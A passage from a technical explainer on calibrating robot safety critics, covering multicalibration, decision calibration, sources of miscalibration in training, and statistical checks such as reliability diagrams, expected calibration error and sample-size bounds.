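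Multicalibration prevents this for a chosen collection of groups, by requiring calibration inside each one:

P(F = 1 | q(X) = p, X in S) = p, for every estimate p and every group S in the collection

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about lenders who assign everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That estimate can be calibrated for the community as a whole and still be too low for its creditworthy members. For the robot, a critic that is multicalibrated for floor type can't give 0.05 to every turn. Unlike the pooled critic, it also stays calibrated if the robot moves to a building with more wet floors, as long as the failure rate on each type of floor stays the same.

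The groups may overlap, but they must be reasonably large, and a simple computation on the available data must determine which cases belong to them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest defining groups by combinations of four attributes or by small decision trees. For a robot, one group might be "wet floor, heavy load, high speed". If the robot cannot sense water, nobody can reasonably expect its critic to be calibrated on wet floors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor always exists for groups that meet these restrictions, and that it is only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups. They also show how to make an existing predictor multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy.

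These restrictions exclude groups that people can identify only from the outcome. Critic B gave an estimate of 0.05 for 45% of the turns that ended in a fall, so an investigator who reviews only the falls could easily conclude that B is broken, although it is calibrated. Dawid's calibration theorem likewise allows tests on almost any set of days, provided they are selected using only information from before the outcome. Days that follow a rainy day are a fair test of a rain forecaster, and a critic can be fairly tested on turns that follow a stumble, but not on turns selected because they ended in a fall.

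The strictest requirement is that the estimate be right in every state, or at least for every input the critic can receive: q(x) = P(F = 1 | X = x). Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that nobody can achieve this from a small sample, because it would take essentially perfect predictions. A robot's camera may never record the same image twice, in which case nobody can measure how often failure follows a given image.

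The right value also depends on the critic's inputs, as with the corridors that looked identical to a camera. *On Individual Risk* (2014) makes the same point about a student about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails other exams or the rate at which other students fail statistics.

### Why calibration makes a threshold meaningful

A threshold of 0.10 looks like a limit on risk. The argument that it really is one has two premises and a conclusion:

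1. The filter allows a turn only if its estimate is at most 0.10.
2. Among turns with the same estimate p, a fraction p ends in a fall.
3. Therefore, the failure rate among allowed turns equals their average estimate, which is at most 0.10.

Calibration supplies the second premise and lets the owner derive the threshold from the losses assigned to each outcome. Suppose a fall has a loss of 9, an unnecessary handover to the backup controller has a loss of 1, and a handover always prevents the fall. Allowing a turn with failure probability p then has an expected loss of 9p. Blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p, because the handover is unnecessary only when the robot would have stayed upright. Blocking has the lower expected loss once p exceeds 0.10.

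Gopalan and Hu apply the same numbers to the decision whether to carry an umbrella, and they prove a general result. If a predictor is calibrated, no rule for choosing actions from its estimates does better on average than acting as if the estimates were the true probabilities. Conversely, if this holds for every decision problem, the predictor is calibrated.

With these costs, B's owner pays 0.45 units per turn on average. C's lower estimate, 0.20, is above the threshold, so the filter blocks every turn and the owner pays 0.90. A's estimate equals the threshold, and its owner pays 0.90 whether the filter allows every turn or none. C ranks turns as well as B does, but this helps its owner only if someone moves the threshold to between 0.20 and 0.90. Jang and colleagues describe this kind of loss when they write that uncalibrated critics can make policies overly cautious and sacrifice performance.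 A is calibrated, so its owner does best by trusting its estimates, but they contain too little information to bring the average below 0.90. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes calibration as strictly weaker than optimal prediction.

The second premise has to hold for the turns the robot makes in use, and the filter's interventions can change which turns those are. Even if it holds, the conclusion covers only the allowed turns taken together. In the building with wet and dry floors, 5% of the allowed turns overall end in a fall, but that doesn't protect someone who works where the floor is always wet. The limit applies there only if the premise is true of wet floors separately.

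Pooled calibration is also not enough when the controller uses other information alongside the estimate. An owner might set the threshold at 0.10 in empty corridors and 0.02 near people. The failure rate among turns allowed near people then depends on whether the critic is calibrated near people, which pooled calibration doesn't guarantee. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) exclude such rules from their analysis because the rules require tools such as multicalibration. They also caution that their guarantees concern average losses, not individual decisions.

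### Decision calibration

The conclusion of the threshold argument needs less than its second premise provides. It needs the average estimate among allowed turns to equal the failure rate among those turns, even if the match fails at individual values. Zhao and colleagues developed this idea into decision calibration, which requires estimates to be correct only as far as they affect the choice of action. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) states the condition compactly: predictions have to be unbiased given the action they lead to. For a safety filter, this means

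E[q(X) | allowed] = P(F = 1 | allowed)

and the same for blocked turns. (The failure rate among blocked turns is the rate at which they would have failed if the filter had allowed them.)

The original definition requires the expected loss, computed as if outcomes followed the estimates, to equal the real average loss. This must hold for a stated set of loss functions and the decision rules that are best for them. Zhao and colleagues derive from this that a user whose loss function is in the set can't do better by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the set. They also show that the user knows the average loss in advance, which matters when outcomes arrive late or never.

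A critic can lead to the right actions without accurately forecasting losses. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) has an example in which half the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but the real frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. A filter that blocks turns with forecasts above 0.5 makes the right decision every time, but its owner expects 40% of the allowed turns to fail when only 20% do. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter also makes wrong decisions, because it blocks turns that fail only 20% of the time.

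When the only outcomes are failure and no failure, decision calibration for every possible loss function is the same as ordinary calibration. The weaker form is more useful when a critic distinguishes several outcomes, such as a fall, a collision and a dropped load. The number of combinations of estimates can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, and checking each combination takes data. A controller that only chooses between continuing, slowing down and stopping doesn't need all those checks. The amount of data needed for Zhao and colleagues' correction method grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes, and the method improved decisions in tests on images of skin lesions.

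Decision calibration applies only to particular decisions, so it may not hold when the threshold changes. Suppose a filter allows turns with estimates below 0.10. A tenth of the turns it allows have an estimate of 0.02 but fail 20% of the time, and the rest have an estimate of 0.08 and fail 6% of the time. The average estimate and the failure rate are both 0.074, so the condition holds for allowed turns. If the owner then lowers the threshold to 0.05 to be safer, the filter allows only the turns with an estimate of 0.02, and the failure rate among allowed turns rises from 7.4% to 20%. A designer who relies on decision calibration therefore has to require it for every threshold the owner might choose.

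Real critics are never perfectly calibrated, so users also need to know how much they can lose by trusting estimates that are slightly wrong. Gopalan and Hu show that, in decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1, this loss is on average at most twice the mean absolute gap between estimate and failure rate. The loss can be much smaller. In one of their examples, the estimates are spread evenly over nearly the whole range and are all too high by the same small amount. If that amount is 0.02, the loss is at most about 0.02², or 0.0004. The error changes the action only when the estimate is within 0.02 of the threshold, where the two actions are almost equally good.

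### Errors in small probabilities

This bound is less reassuring when failures are rare and severe. If a fall counts as a loss of 1 and an unnecessary handover as a loss of 0.005, a mean gap of 0.009 gives a maximum loss of 0.018, which is more than three times the loss from handing over control on every turn.

The effect of a 0.009 gap can also depend on the failure rate. One critic might output 0.001 for turns that fail 1% of the time, while another outputs 0.500 for turns that fail 50.9% of the time. Over 100,000 turns, the first critic predicts 100 falls and about 1,000 occur, while the second predicts 50,000 and about 50,900 occur. Both miss about 900 falls, but the first understates the risk tenfold. With the costs above, the right threshold is about 0.005, so the first critic's error makes the filter allow turns that it should block.

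Both errors add the same amount to the Brier score, 0.009² = 0.000081. The score barely changes even when a critic ignores rare failures altogether. If one turn in 1,000 ends in a fall, a critic that always outputs 0 scores 0.001, and a calibrated one that always outputs 0.001 scores 0.000999. The logarithmic score is more sensitive here. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to what actually happened. The tenfold understatement adds about 87 times as much to this score as the error near 0.5, and an estimate of 0 followed by a fall makes it infinite. Siegert notes that the logarithmic score also splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

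For rare failures, it makes more sense to set the tolerance as a ratio than as an absolute difference. A critic that outputs 0 for a 1% risk is within 0.01 of the true rate, but not within a factor of two or any other factor. The direction of the error also matters, because overstating a risk tenfold leads to unnecessary handovers, while understating it leads to falls. Some methods therefore only require estimates to be at or above the true failure rate.

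## How training makes a safety critic miscalibrated

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both lowest, on average, when the estimate equals the failure rate. A critic that minimised either of them over enough real outcomes would therefore be calibrated. Training falls short of this because the targets often contain the critic's own estimates, the data may come from another policy or a simulator, and the policy keeps changing while the critic learns. These problems have different effects, so an engineer can often tell which one is responsible. Most experiments that measure these errors use critics that predict reward. A few use critics that predict the accumulated cost of violations, which is closer to a failure probability but can exceed 1.

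### Bootstrapping

Suppose that every target in temporal-difference training is too high by 0.001, perhaps because the network can't represent a sharp boundary between a firm stance and a stumble. Each estimate then picks up this 0.001, plus γ times the error in the estimate for the next state. The total error e stops growing when

e = 0.001 + γ · e, so e = 0.001 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 this is 0.1. A robot that could never fall would get an estimated risk of 0.1, and a filter with a threshold of 0.09 would block everything it did. Real failures reduce the error, because a failed state has a known value of 1 and passes no error back. If a robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, only 99% of its next states pass an error back, so the total is 0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or 0.05. Targets that are too low make the critic understate the risk.

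The training loss may not reveal this miscalibration. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed sequence of states with no discount and a known value at the end, the error in any estimate is exactly the sum of the gaps between estimate and target from that state onwards. If 400 gaps are all +0.001, the first estimate is wrong by 0.4. If each gap is independently +0.001 or −0.001 with equal probability, most of them cancel, and the typical error is √400 × 0.001 = 0.02. The training loss, the mean squared gap, is 0.000001 in both cases.

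Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured the effect on a simulated combination lock, a chain of 256 to 4,096 states where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared a standard Q-learning network that bootstraps after every step with one that bootstraps after every 64 steps. The gaps between estimates and targets were similar for both networks, but the one-step network's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the chain. Larger networks and slower updates helped little or not at all.

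This was a reward critic, and rewards on the chain add up to thousands. An estimate of failure probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the sizes of the errors don't carry over to safety critics. The pattern of errors should still carry over, because safety critics use the same recursion. An engineer can look for estimates that are accurate just before a fall and get steadily worse for earlier states, even though the training loss is small.

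Bootstrapping less often reduces the build-up of bias. According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), a target that spans h steps changes the growth factor from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). With h = 5 and γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.001 grows to 0.02 instead of 0.1. But the target depends on the actions recorded during those five steps, which a different policy may have chosen.

### Stopping early

Bootstrapping passes information about failures back one transition at a time, so a critic that starts at 0 for every unfailed state takes time to reflect distant ones. For the robot with a 1% chance of falling at each step, the correct discounted value at γ = 0.99 is 0.497. After 50 training sweeps, each updating all the estimates once, the critic outputs 0.315 because it leaves out every failure more than 50 steps ahead. A lagging target network slows the process further.

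Training usually produces an underestimate, but the direction of the error depends on the initial estimates. If a network initially outputs 0.5 everywhere, its estimate for a robot that can't fall is still 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.30 after 50 sweeps. Resuming training reveals either error, because estimates for earlier states keep drifting in one direction after those for states close to failure have settled.

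van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list early stopping among the reasons why value estimates can be informative but on the wrong scale. As a stress test, they gave a neural reward critic for a simulated hopping robot only 100 gradient updates, and this left a substantial error of scale.

### Optimisation against the critic

When a policy minimises risk, the safety critic's training target uses the next action with the lowest estimated risk. If the estimates are noisy, the lowest is likely to be too low, so the critic comes to underestimate risk. The same selection effect makes Q-learning overestimate reward when it maximises reward, because its target uses the next action with the highest estimated value.

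Suppose several actions all have a true risk of 0.10, and the critic independently estimates each one at 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability. Its estimates are right on average, but the lower of two averages 0.075, and the lowest of ten is almost always 0.05. The robot takes the action with the lowest estimate, which still has a true risk of 0.10, and training uses 0.05 as the target for the preceding state. A policy trained by gradient descent does the same thing more gradually, by shifting its actions toward lower estimates. Recovery RL's recovery policy is especially prone to choosing underestimated actions because it is trained only to lower the estimate.

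The best measurements of this miscalibration come from cost critics. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian learner that reuses old data. They repeatedly paused training, ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often broke its constraint. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) averaged over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimates in two other constrained learners, CPO and PID Lagrangian, across several simulated tasks.

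Both papers attribute the underestimates to minimising over noisy estimates. The measurements clearly show the error, but they don't isolate its cause. A cost critic whose outputs start near zero would also be too low for much of training, because its outputs would not yet have risen to the true values. The two causes can act together.

Lagrangian training can make the problem worse. Wu and colleagues point out that if the true cost is above the limit but the estimate is below it, the multiplier falls when it should rise. This weakens the penalty for risk, and the policy becomes riskier.

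Jang and colleagues warn that EigenSafe may overrate safety before its policy has stabilised, which fits this explanation. They call such bias common in reinforcement learning and particularly problematic for safety. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports significant overestimates by the reward critic in TD-MPC2, a method that plans a few steps ahead with a learned model. On a simulated running task with a planning horizon of one step, the error grew almost linearly over 2 million training steps, with no clear sign of levelling off.

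An engineer can test for this problem by running the policy's preferred actions and randomly chosen ones from the same states, then comparing the critic's estimates with the outcomes. If optimisation is responsible, the critic underestimates risk mainly for the preferred actions. A common countermeasure, which Shithil and Liu use in SEVI, is to deliberately push the estimate upwards by training two critics and using the higher estimate.

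### Data from other policies

The pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to old data can be large. Suppose that after the robot takes a careful step, 2% of runs end in a fall if the current policy continues, but 30% did when a reckless early policy continued. If the early policy supplied 40% of the records, a critic fitted to all of them outputs 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.132 for a step whose risk under the current policy is 0.02.

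Leaving out all the reckless data isn't a solution, because, as Srinivasan and colleagues point out, the critic also needs examples of unsafe situations.

One-step training avoids the pessimism if the trainer draws the next action from the current policy, but the critic may then have to evaluate actions that aren't in the data. When the trainer can't draw new actions, EigenSafe uses the recorded ones, and Jang and colleagues state that the result then describes the policy that generated the data.

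Longer targets make this harder to avoid. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that multi-step targets from stored data leave it unclear which policy the value function describes. Xu and colleagues show that the bias from poor recorded actions is systematic, so it doesn't average out. Their method extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic, which again predicts reward, values that action at least as highly as the best of several sampled alternatives. On a combination lock with known true values, the method had the lowest estimation error at every target length they tested.

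Data from other policies can also make a critic too optimistic. A critic trained on records of a skilled operator who catches most stumbles will understate the risk of a clumsier policy. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which covers learning from fixed datasets, warns mainly about underestimates of cost. The direction of the error depends on whether the earlier policy was more or less dangerous than the current one. In either case, the estimates match outcomes in the old records but not in new runs of the current policy from similar states.

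### Resampling rare failures

If only 1% of runs fail, a trainer may balance the training set so that half of its runs are failures. Each failed run then counts 99 times as much, relative to a successful one, as it does in real use. In every situation, this multiplies the odds of failure by 99, where the odds are the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing. A critic that fits the balanced set perfectly gives these estimates:

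| True failure probability | Real odds | Odds in the balanced set | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 99 to 999 | 9% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 99% |

The ranking is still correct, so a test of discrimination wouldn't detect the problem. Let r be the real failure rate and r′ the rate in the training set. The odds multiplier k and the corrected probability p for a critic's output q are

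k = [r′ / (1 − r′)] / [r / (1 − r)]

p = q / [q + k · (1 − q)]

With k = 99, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 49.5) = 0.01. On runs not selected by outcome, the average estimate of a critic distorted this way is far above the failure rate. The ratio of predicted to observed odds is the same at every level of risk, which distinguishes resampling from most other causes of miscalibration.

The formula is correct only if the trainer selected runs by their outcome alone. It does not apply to collecting more data from dangerous situations, which changes how often the critic sees those situations but not how often they lead to failure. For SAC-Loco, Zhang and colleagues saved states from just before falls but labelled each one by the outcome of a new run from that state. Those labels need no correction unless something outside the critic's inputs, such as a slippery floor, contributed to the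 original fall and is still present in the new run.

The formula also fails if the trainer oversamples single transitions for bootstrapping. A robot with a 0.1% chance of falling at each step has a 0.095 risk of falling over 100 steps. If transitions that end in a fall appear ten times too often, the apparent chance per step rises to 0.99%, and the risk over 100 steps becomes 0.631. The formula with k = 10 lowers this only to 0.146, because the distortion has compounded over the steps. A reliable correction has to be made during training, by giving each oversampled transition a tenth of the normal weight in the loss.

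Training sets often contain many failures because failures are so informative. In EigenSafe's almond task, Jang and colleagues trained on 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones, a failure rate of 58%. Any survival rate calculated from that critic would describe those demonstrations rather than the robot in ordinary use.

A balanced sample can also mislead whoever sets the threshold. Shithil and Liu set theirs using equal numbers of successful and failed runs. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of failing runs and wrongly flags 10% of successful ones. In a balanced sample, 90% of the flagged runs are real failures. If only 1% of runs fail in use, about 8% of the flagged runs are real failures.

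### Time limits recorded as safe endings

Training runs usually stop after a fixed number of steps. If the critic estimates the risk of a fall within that time, recording a run that reaches the limit as safe is correct. But if the critic is supposed to estimate risk beyond the limit, the run's outcome is unknown, and recording it as safe makes the estimates too low.

Temporal-difference training makes a critic underestimate the risk of failure if it treats a timeout as a safe ending and sets the last target to 0. The target should be γ times the estimate for the state the robot had reached. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, training runs last 200 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.999. The correct discounted value is 0.091, but a critic that can't see the elapsed time and is trained with a target of 0 at every timeout converges to about 0.017. Only one transition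 in 200 has the wrong target, but this discount factor gives an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps, so nearly every estimate depends on several such transitions.

Monte Carlo labels have the same problem in a simpler form. A robot that is stumbling when time runs out gets the same label as one standing firmly. The trainer can extend such runs, or use methods from survival analysis that treat the outcome as unknown after the cut-off. To check for the error, an engineer can restart some runs from their last state. If robots soon fall when the critic rated a fall as unlikely, that suggests the time limit is the cause. So does a rise in the critic's estimates when training runs are made longer.

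### Loss functions and overconfident networks

In practice, squared error and cross-entropy, the training version of the logarithmic score, correct small probabilities at very different speeds. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, they would give the same result, because both are lowest when the critic predicts the average target, even if the targets are estimates between 0 and 1.

Many networks end in a sigmoid, a function that converts any number z into a value q between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss with respect to z determines how strongly an example changes the network. For a target y, the slopes are

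squared error: 2 · (q − y) · q · (1 − q)

cross-entropy: q − y

Training a critic with a sigmoid output on squared error can leave its estimates stuck near 0 or 1. If the critic outputs 0.001 where the failure rate is 0.01, the gradient at the sigmoid's input is about 500 times smaller than with cross-entropy. Situations with estimates near 0.5 therefore dominate training, and an estimate that has fallen too low may stay there. Estimates near 1 may likewise stay too high. One warning sign is a group of situations with estimates near zero and a failure rate several times higher. Removing the sigmoid eliminates the slowdown, but the critic can then output impossible probabilities such as −0.02.

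SQRL and Recovery RL both train their safety critics with squared error. Park and colleagues use cross-entropy to train the value functions in SHARSA, their method for long tasks, so cross-entropy can work with bootstrapped targets. Their experiments measure success at reaching goals and don't test whether cross-entropy gives better calibrated failure probabilities.

A safety critic trained with cross-entropy can still become overconfident. A large network can memorise its training data, and a state with a 10% risk of failure that appears only once has a label of either 0 or 1. Repeated training pushes the estimate towards that label, so low estimates become too low and high ones too high. Bootstrapping softens the labels, but the target still depends on the one next state in the record, and a chance fall can raise the estimates all along the path that led to it. Typically, the training loss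 keeps dropping while the loss on held-out runs rises. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) found that safety predictors using camera images were commonly overconfident when their output was above 0.5.

### States with no recorded failures

If a robot has passed through a situation 20 times and the true risk of failure is 5% each time, there is a 36% chance that the records contain no failure. A critic that closely fits records without failures will output a value near 0. For situations the robot has never been in, the critic's output depends on how the network extrapolates, and is likely to be low if most of the data is safe.

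Jang and colleagues acknowledge that EigenSafe may struggle to distinguish safe regions from regions with little data. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that the pre-training data covers every state and action the robot meets later, and leave inputs outside that data to future work. Mistaking a lack of data for safety is more dangerous when a policy minimises the estimate, because falsely low values lead it to choose the actions on which the critic has the least information. Shithil and Liu's results suggest that the effect is large in practice, since a trigger for poorly supported estimates roughly halved the number of unsafe events.

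One way to find such states is to train several critics that differ only in their initial weights. Wu and colleagues do this and use the spread of the estimates as a measure of missing data. A wide spread is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but a narrow spread is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because all the critics may extrapolate from the same safe records to the same low value.

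### Simulators that differ from the hardware

A critic that is perfectly calibrated in simulation can still be miscalibrated on the real robot. Suppose the chance of a fall is 0.1% per step in simulation, but a worn foot makes it 0.2% on the hardware. Over 200 steps, the critic would predict a risk of 0.18 when the real risk is 0.33. The critic would overestimate the risk if the simulator were harsher than reality, perhaps because its designers added strong pushes to make the policy robust.

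Simulation and hardware may differ in how failures are labeled as well as in physics. Shithil and Liu take failure labels from the simulator's internal state in simulation and from annotations on the real robot. If the critic's estimates exceed the recorded failure rate on hardware, the real robot may fail less often than the simulated one, or the annotator may have missed failures.

The basic check is to compare the critic's estimates with outcomes in held-out simulated runs and in hardware runs from similar situations. If the estimates match the simulated outcomes but not the hardware outcomes, the error probably comes from the simulator or the labels. Park, Wu, Gao and their colleagues couldn't detect this error because they took their true values from the same simulated environments used to train the critics.

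## Checking a critic against observed failures

Each of these faults leaves a gap between estimates and outcomes, and an engineer can measure that gap only with runs that played no part in training. The check has six steps:

1. Define the failure event: what counts as failure, by when, and which policy finishes the run.
2. Freeze the policy and the critic. If either keeps learning, the results describe a mixture of several versions.
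3. Run fresh rollouts under the conditions of use. If the critic estimates the risk of an unfiltered policy, the filter has to be off, because an intervention hides the outcome.
4. Pair each estimate with its outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
5. Group the pairs by estimate.
6. Compare each group's mean estimate with the fraction of its cases that failed.

The test data must keep failures in their natural proportion. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* resamples its test sets so that half the cases are unsafe at every prediction horizon. Even a perfect critic would fail a calibration check on such data, because rebalancing distorts the measured failure rates. Rebalancing the training data distorts a critic's estimates in the same way.

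### Reliability diagrams

Suppose an engineer simulates 2,000 walks, notes the critic's estimate at one randomly chosen moment of each, and records whether the robot falls within the next ten seconds.

| Estimate | Cases | Mean estimate | Falls | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 1,200 | 0.008 | 12 | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.017 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 500 | 0.050 | 41 | 0.082 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
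| 0.10 to 0.50 | 240 | 0.220 | 60 | 0.250 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Above 0.50 | 60 | 0.700 | 45 | 0.750 | 0.62 to 0.85 |

The interval is the range of true failure rates reasonably compatible with the count. Only the second group gives clear evidence of a fault, since the critic predicted 25 falls there and 41 happened. In the other three groups, the mean estimate lies inside the interval.

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with the mean estimate on the horizontal axis and the failure rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated critic's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation, and points above the diagonal mean that the critic understates risk. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used such diagrams in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* to show that image classifiers had become overconfident. They point out that the diagram does not show how many cases each group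 contains, so an engineer should print the counts beside it. For a safety critic, logarithmic axes also help, because the estimates that matter most would otherwise be too close together in one corner to read.

Engineers can add consistency bars, which *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) describes as the range in which deviations are likely even if the model is calibrated. If the critic were calibrated, the second group would usually have about 16 to 35 falls, so the observed 41 is outside the bar. Engineers can instead compute a confidence interval from the observed count, which gives a range of plausible true rates. With either method, checking many groups produces false alarms. If the critic is calibrated in all of 20 groups, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 95% level can reach 64%.

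The choice of groups strongly affects the result. With ten equal-width groups, 1,700 of the 2,000 cases would fall into the first, where the mean estimate is 0.020 and the failure rate is 0.031, and the fault would look much milder. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew diagrams for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width groups, and the diagrams differed drastically.

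Their remedy uses isotonic regression to form the groups from the data. It sorts the cases by estimate and merges neighbours wherever the failure rate falls as the estimate rises. If four groups of equal size fail at 2%, 6%, 4% and 20%, the middle two become one group at 5%. The method has no settings to adjust, but it assumes that true failure rates never fall as estimates rise. Dimitriadis and colleagues call that assumption natural, but it is less safe for a critic that outputs values near zero in situations absent from its training data. If cases rated below 0.001 fail 3% of the time and those just above fail 0.5% of the time, the method merges them and hides the most dangerous error. An engineer should therefore check the lowest estimates separately.

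Errors can also cancel inside a group, as with the wet and dry floors that share one estimate. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a grouping diagram, which plots separate rates for two kinds of case within each range of estimates. An engineer who knows which floors were wet could use it to reveal the canceling errors.

### Why summary numbers mislead

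Researchers often reduce the diagram to one number. Let group g contain n_g of the n cases, with mean estimate q_g and failure rate f_g. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) · |f_g − q_g|

MCE = max |f_g − q_g|

For the critic in the table, the ECE is 0.014 and the MCE is 0.05. Guo and colleagues suggest the MCE for high-risk applications, where the worst deviation matters. But here the MCE comes from the 60 cases with the highest estimates, where the gap could be due to chance, and it does not measure the gap in the group with the real fault. The problem is worse when a group has a single case, because an estimate of 0.3 then gives a gap of either 0.3 or 0.7, however good the critic is.

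The ECE has the opposite weakness, because a serious error in a rare situation hardly changes it. Suppose a critic assigns a failure probability of 0.2 to 1% of states, although 60% of those states end in failure, and is right about all the others. Its ECE is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. But a filter with a threshold of 0.25 would let the robot continue from those states, where it fails more often than not.

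Chance also inflates the ECE. Take 100 cases that all have a true risk of 10% and an estimate of 0.10. The number of failures will rarely be exactly ten, and the average gap between the observed rate and 0.10 is about

√(2 · 0.1 · 0.9 / (π · 100)) = 0.024

The ECE takes absolute values, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel, and ten such groups would give an ECE of about 0.024. A perfectly calibrated critic tested on 1,000 cases can therefore have an ECE six times as high as the dangerous critic would have with unlimited data.

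Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The usual estimate, with 15 groups of equal width, was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. Groups with equal numbers of cases gave more accurate estimates. They recommend two corrected estimators. The first subtracts the error expected from chance, and the second uses the largest number of groups for which the observed rate still rises from each group to the next. When they used the standard measure to choose a recalibration method for each of ten image classifiers, they found the best method for three, compared with seven when they used the second estimator.

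Grouping causes a second, downward bias in the measured error. If half the cases in a group have an estimate of 0.01 and fail 7% of the time, and the others have an estimate of 0.07 and fail 1% of the time, the average estimate and the failure rate are both 0.04, so the gap is zero even though every estimate is wrong by 0.06. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, with unlimited data, the grouped error never exceeds the true one, and gives an example where the true error is 0.5 and the grouped one is close to zero. Narrower groups reduce this bias but contain fewer cases, which increases the inflation by chance. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without assumptions about the critic, no estimator can reliably recover the squared version of the ECE from a finite sample.

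*V-ECE* (2026) describes a method that at least makes the direction of the error predictable. It learns a correction from one part of the data and measures how much that correction improves the score on the rest. A poor correction can only lower the result, so noise doesn't make a well-calibrated critic look miscalibrated. More simply, an engineer can compute the ECE that chance alone would produce by replacing each outcome with the toss of a coin weighted by the critic's estimate, recalculating the ECE, and repeating this a thousand times. An observed ECE in the middle of those thousand values is no evidence of miscalibration.

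### How many runs a check needs

The intervals in the table are exact 95% binomial intervals, which use the probability of each count instead of a bell-curve approximation. The upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Five failures in 100 runs give an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%, and 50 in 1,000 give one from 3.7% to 6.5%. To measure a group's failure rate of 5% to within one percentage point, an engineer needs about 1,800 independent cases from that group alone.

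When no run fails, the calculation is simpler. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a controller completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This approximation, known as the rule of three, is good when n is above 30. The bound is about 1% after 300 runs without a failure but about 14% after 20, so a 20-run test with no failures can't distinguish a critic that correctly outputs 0.01 from one that outputs 0.01 when the true risk is 10%.

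Tests on real robots usually include only a few dozen trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies of robot arms use 20 to 40, and *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 60. Even after 60 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. *X2Real* (2026) attributes the small number of trials to the limited number of robots and test environments available.

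When engineers can run only a few tests, they can learn more by choosing situations according to the critic's estimate. The failure rate among situations with similar estimates doesn't depend on how many of them the engineers test, as long as the tested ones are typical of the group, so it makes sense to run extra tests where the estimate is near the filter's threshold and an error in it changes the action.

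Ordinary intervals also assume that the engineer fixed the number of runs in advance, so they don't hold if the engineer keeps testing until the result looks clear. Snyder and colleagues' method for comparing two policies permits early stopping. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies the score by a factor above 1 if the new policy did better and below 1 if it did worse. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of fixed size.

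The same method works for a critic. Suppose the critic estimates a failure probability of 0.05, and the engineer multiplies the score by 0.75 after each safe run and by 5.75 after each failure. If the estimate is right, the average factor is 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 5.75 = 1, so a score of 20 is strong evidence that the critic understates the risk. If the true failure rate is 20%, the score reaches 20 after roughly 30 runs on average. A small hardware test can therefore reveal a gross underestimate, but is far too small to confirm that a low estimate is correct.

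### Time steps from one rollout

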